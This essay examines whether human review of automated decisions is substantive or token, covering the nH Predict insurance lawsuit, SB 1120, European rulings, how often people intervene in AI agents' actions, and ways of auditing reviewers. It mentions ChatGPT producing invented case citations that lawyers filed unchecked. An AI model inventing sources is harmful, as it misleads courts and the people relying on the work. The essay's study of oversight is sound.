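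Even on this account, the tool could influence who loses cover, because it helps determine when the insurer considers stopping payment. The staff's targets may matter more. According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's predictions, and staff who missed it risked discipline. A coordinator whose patients kept staying longer than predicted would have had a reason to send more of them to the doctors, even if managers applied the target to an average and let individual stays vary.

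The lawsuit is also the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The complaint alleges that about 90% of challenged refusals were reversed, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. These figures don't show how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate among the rest is probably lower than 90%.

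Refusals rose as UnitedHealthcare automated more of its work. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority's staff, found that the company refused 10.9% of advance requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. When the company tested one automated model, reviews became faster and refusals increased. The minutes of a company committee attributed the increase to evidence that the original reviewers had missed, so the model may have corrected mistakes or steered reviewers towards refusing. The staff report did not establish that technology caused the overall rise. The figures also cover only requests made before that care began, and UnitedHealth says that its doctors never relied on nH Predict to refuse those. In a July 2026 letter, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted that UnitedHealthcare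 and other insurers now say they are making such requests less of a burden.

The remaining dispute in the lawsuit is whether UnitedHealthcare kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, but not the tool's source code (*Order*, 2026). Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs must ask to represent a wider class by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

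The patients want compensation partly for overpaying for insurance, since they say they paid for review by clinicians and did not get it. UnitedHealth wants to argue that the law protects premiums filed with regulators from this kind of claim. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that the company raised this defence too late. If the patients' theory succeeds, token review could itself become expensive, because patients would not have to prove that any particular refusal was wrong. But insurers could also respond by promising less clinical review.

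### California's clinician rule

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make those decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators can inspect it.

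The statute rules out the kind of review ProPublica described, because a doctor who signs fifty refusals in ten seconds can't have considered fifty medical histories. Such reviews may already have been illegal. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica it was hard to see how a review lasting seconds could comply with the state's existing rules.

SB 1120 does less to prevent a doctor from opening every file for 40 seconds and reading an AI summary. California generally gives insurers five business days to decide a request, or 72 hours if it is urgent, but sets no minimum time for reading one. The statute does not require insurers to report how often clinicians reject the software's suggestion or how many denials turn out to be wrong. A regulator could ask for these figures in an audit, but an insurer that never collected them would have little to provide.

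SB 1120 also leaves out many patients, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage (the private plans for older people at issue in the nH Predict case) and employer plans that pay claims from the employer's own money.

### When European law counts a human as real

European courts have examined the human reviewer's role more closely. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. A firm can avoid the article by involving a person in the decision, so it has a reason to add a token reviewer. European data protection authorities therefore say in their guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority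 and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice addressed another way around the rule in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refuse a loan when the score is poor.

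The court looked at how much the score determined the outcome, not whether someone at the bank had signed the refusal. The override rate is therefore useful evidence in court, because a lender that almost never departs from the score will struggle to show that its staff decide anything. But a lender might also rarely depart from the score because the score is excellent.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers at Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that specialist staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the staff had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before the decision. It concluded that the human part was not much more than a symbolic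 act.

In a related case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the same court asked whether a person had intervened at all and how seriously the result affected the driver. It applied Article 22 to automatic deductions from drivers' pay, and to the fraud scores and earnings profiles that Ola's software produced.

The Uber ruling is probably more useful for distinguishing substantive from token review, because it put the burden on the company to explain who its reviewers were and what they did. But the court considered only a few drivers. It did not ask how many innocent drivers the Kraków team had kept from being deactivated, which would have been better evidence than the team's qualifications.

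### How often people step in with AI agents

Reviewers of insurance claims or fraud alerts see one decision at a time. An AI agent may take dozens of actions before it finishes a task, so a firm also has to decide how many to allow before a person reviews them. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a December 2025 paper by Melissa Pan and colleagues, surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 deployed systems in detail. In 68% of cases, the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Developers called reliability their biggest problem, and 74% relied mainly on people to judge the quality of an agent's work.

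Unreliability alone could produce these limits. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it completes about 90% of ten-step tasks and 61% of fifty-step tasks. At 95% a step, it completes only 60% of ten-step tasks. A firm would want a person to step in early even if nobody could sue it. The survey may understate the role of liability, since it asked people who build agents and not the lawyers and insurance managers who might have stopped a project earlier. Still, it is a reason to doubt that liability explains every case where a human remains in the loop. Limits that exist only because agents are unreliable should loosen as agents become more reliable.

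Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, describes how review changes as people get used to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners.

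Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching for trouble. This is plausible and may be an improvement, because a programmer who approves hundreds of harmless commands will soon stop reading them. But the figures don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments, or how many errors went through while nobody was watching. Programmers can also usually undo a bad change, which isn't true of a payment or a refused operation.

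On Anthropic's wider service for developers, a person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of agents' actions, and 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. These are estimates, because the company used its own model to classify the actions. The irreversible actions seem an obvious place for careful review. At that rate, a firm whose agents took a million actions would have about 8,000 of them to check.

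### Lawyers who file invented cases

Lawyers are a good test of whether personal responsibility makes people actually check AI output. They sign their filings, judges can punish them individually, and anyone with a legal database can find out in minutes whether a case exists. Courts have become harsher since a judge fined the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* $5,000 in 2023. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were invented. He said he had written the brief himself, asked ChatGPT to improve it, and not read the result before filing.

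In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in July 2025, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow added invented citations from ChatGPT to motions in an Alabama prison case, and his colleagues did not check them. Judge Anna Manasco reprimanded three of the firm's lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She wrote that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there would not be so many cases to cite. She did not punish the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and, in her view, acted reasonably. The penalty therefore fell on the individual lawyers, though in this case they could easily have prevented the mistake.

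The number of known cases has kept rising. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a database of them, said in 2025 that he had gone from finding about two a week to two or three a day. Many involve people who represent themselves and so have no law licence at risk. Far more lawyers now use AI and far more judges look for invented cases, so the rise does not prove that sanctions have failed. The database also includes only failures that somebody noticed, and there is no count of the briefs that lawyers checked properly.

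A modest fine might also fail to deter lawyers because checking citations can cost them more. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that checking a brief takes $600 of a lawyer's time, that 5% of unchecked briefs contain an invented case, and that someone notices half of those. A $10,000 fine would then cost a lawyer who doesn't check an average of $250 a brief. The fine would have to reach $24,000 to match the cost of checking. Being removed from a case can cost more than that, so Manasco's approach may work better, at least for lawyers who hear about it. A court could test this by checking a random sample of filings before and after it adopted tougher sanctions.

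### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Some scholars think that rules requiring human oversight do harm even when firms obey them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He objects that people can't do what the policies ask of them, which fits the experiments on automation bias, and that the policies make it easier to adopt bad systems. An agency that could not defend an unreliable algorithm on its merits can point to the official who has the final say, and can blame that official if something goes wrong. Before an agency adopts a system, Green would require it to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and to present evidence that its form of oversight works.

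Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that legislators often add a person without saying what the person is for. They list nine roles, including correcting errors, keeping the system going in an emergency, slowing it down, treating people with dignity, giving reasons, and being accountable. Someone who is good at one of these jobs may be useless at another. For example, an official who listens sympathetically to a rejected applicant serves the applicant's dignity even if she can't change the decision, but a law that relied on her to correct errors would fail.

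Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, online Digest) applies this criticism to negligence. If the law demands a task that people can't reliably perform, the reviewer will almost inevitably breach her duty and become a "liability sponge". Htin applies the Hand formula to a hospital that buys an AI tool because it detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see. The burden of checking such a result by eye is close to infinite, so a court might conclude that nobody was negligent. This seems too pessimistic, because the hospital can compare the tool's results with later biopsies.

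Htin proposes keeping human review but redesigning it. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities. To meet this duty, it could, for example, make a judge write down her reasons before she sees a risk score, show a loan officer when the model is unsure, and train staff to spot the system's failures. A developer whose system caused unexplained harm would be presumed negligent unless it had followed a recognised safety standard, and both developer and deployer would have to monitor the system after release.

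The duties on deployers address the right problem, but the developer's defence could create a new way to avoid liability by completing paperwork. A developer can follow every step of a risk management standard and still sell a system that nobody can check. Like the proposed RISE Act, which would protect developers when a professional uses their product, the defence rewards developers for supplying documents whether or not anyone catches more errors.

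A large Swedish trial of breast screening gives some support to the idea that well-designed review can work. Kristina Lång and colleagues divided more than 100,000 women into two groups. In one, two radiologists read each scan as usual. In the other, AI software first estimated the risk, and then one radiologist read most scans and two read the riskiest. In the second group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and the screening found 29% more cancers. The trial had no group without radiologists, so it can't show how much they added to the software. But it is close to the kind of evidence Green wants, and it tested the whole arrangement in ordinary clinics, where cancers are rare.

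### A formal classification

Even a careful reviewer can do only what the system allows. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow an idea from the theory of computation to describe this. They treat the machine as a program that sometimes stops to ask a person a question. They call it a real query if different answers could lead to different sets of possible results, leaving aside the option of stopping the program altogether. This gives three main arrangements:

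- **Trivial monitoring:** the machine asks no real queries, and the person can only let it finish or stop it.
- **Endpoint action:** the machine asks one real query at the end, and the person's answer is the output.
- **Involved interaction:** the machine asks several real queries, and possibly an unlimited number, as it works.

Their example is a route planner. A driver who can only accept or reject one route is trivially monitoring it. If she picks from several routes the planner offers, she is taking an endpoint action. If she helps choose the destination, the stops and the type of road along the way, she is involved throughout.

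Cigna's batches, as former employees described them, look like trivial monitoring, since the doctor could either submit the refusals or not. UnitedHealth says its doctors make an individual decision at the end, which would be an endpoint action. The patients allege, in effect, that the doctors' answers made no real difference. The classification clarifies what the two sides disagree about, but settling the dispute requires evidence of how the system behaves when a doctor disagrees with it.

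Chiodo and colleagues think that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, partly because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. But it creates a legal problem, because the more often the person and the machine hand work back and forth, the harder it is to say who caused a mistake. A firm that wants a clear person to blame would prefer to have one person sign off at the end. The classification also doesn't measure how well people review the machine's work, since a doctor with full power over the final answer can still agree with the machine every time.

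### Measuring substantive review

Time per case is the easiest thing to measure, and it is better for detecting token review than for proving substantive review. A doctor can't read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a doctor who spends four minutes on a case may have read the file or may have been doing something else. The figure is more informative when an auditor compares it with the length of the file and the time a careful reviewer needs, and looks at the shortest reviews as well as the average.

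Some insurers may start to ask about override rates, but a good reviewer and a useless one can have the same rate. Suppose an AI system drafts 10,000 refusals and 200 of them are wrong. One nurse overturns 150, including 120 of the wrong ones. Another overturns 150 at random and catches about three of the wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 1.5%, but the first leaves 80 patients with a wrongful refusal and the second leaves about 197.

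A health insurer can tell such nurses apart by planting errors in the queue, which costs less than having independent doctors judge a sample of their decisions. Airports already do this, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to see whether the screener notices. If a nurse approved a planted refusal, the insurer would have to withdraw it before a letter went out. If she caught 60 out of 100 planted errors, her true rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. If she caught 12 out of 20, it could be from about 36% to 81%, so a small test can't distinguish a mediocre reviewer from a good one. The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real mistakes, because a nurse who catches obvious errors may still miss the real ones.

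A reviewer who finds errors also needs the authority to stop the system. Overturning one refusal helps only that patient, and if the software is fetching the wrong scans, somebody has to be able to halt the whole batch. An auditor can ask who has that power, how often anyone has used it, how long the system took to stop, and what happened to the person who stopped it. The last question may be the most important, and few companies would answer it voluntarily. The court in Minnesota has ordered UnitedHealth to produce records going back to 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and doctors. Those records could show whether coordinators were punished for letting patients stay longer than nH Predict had forecast.
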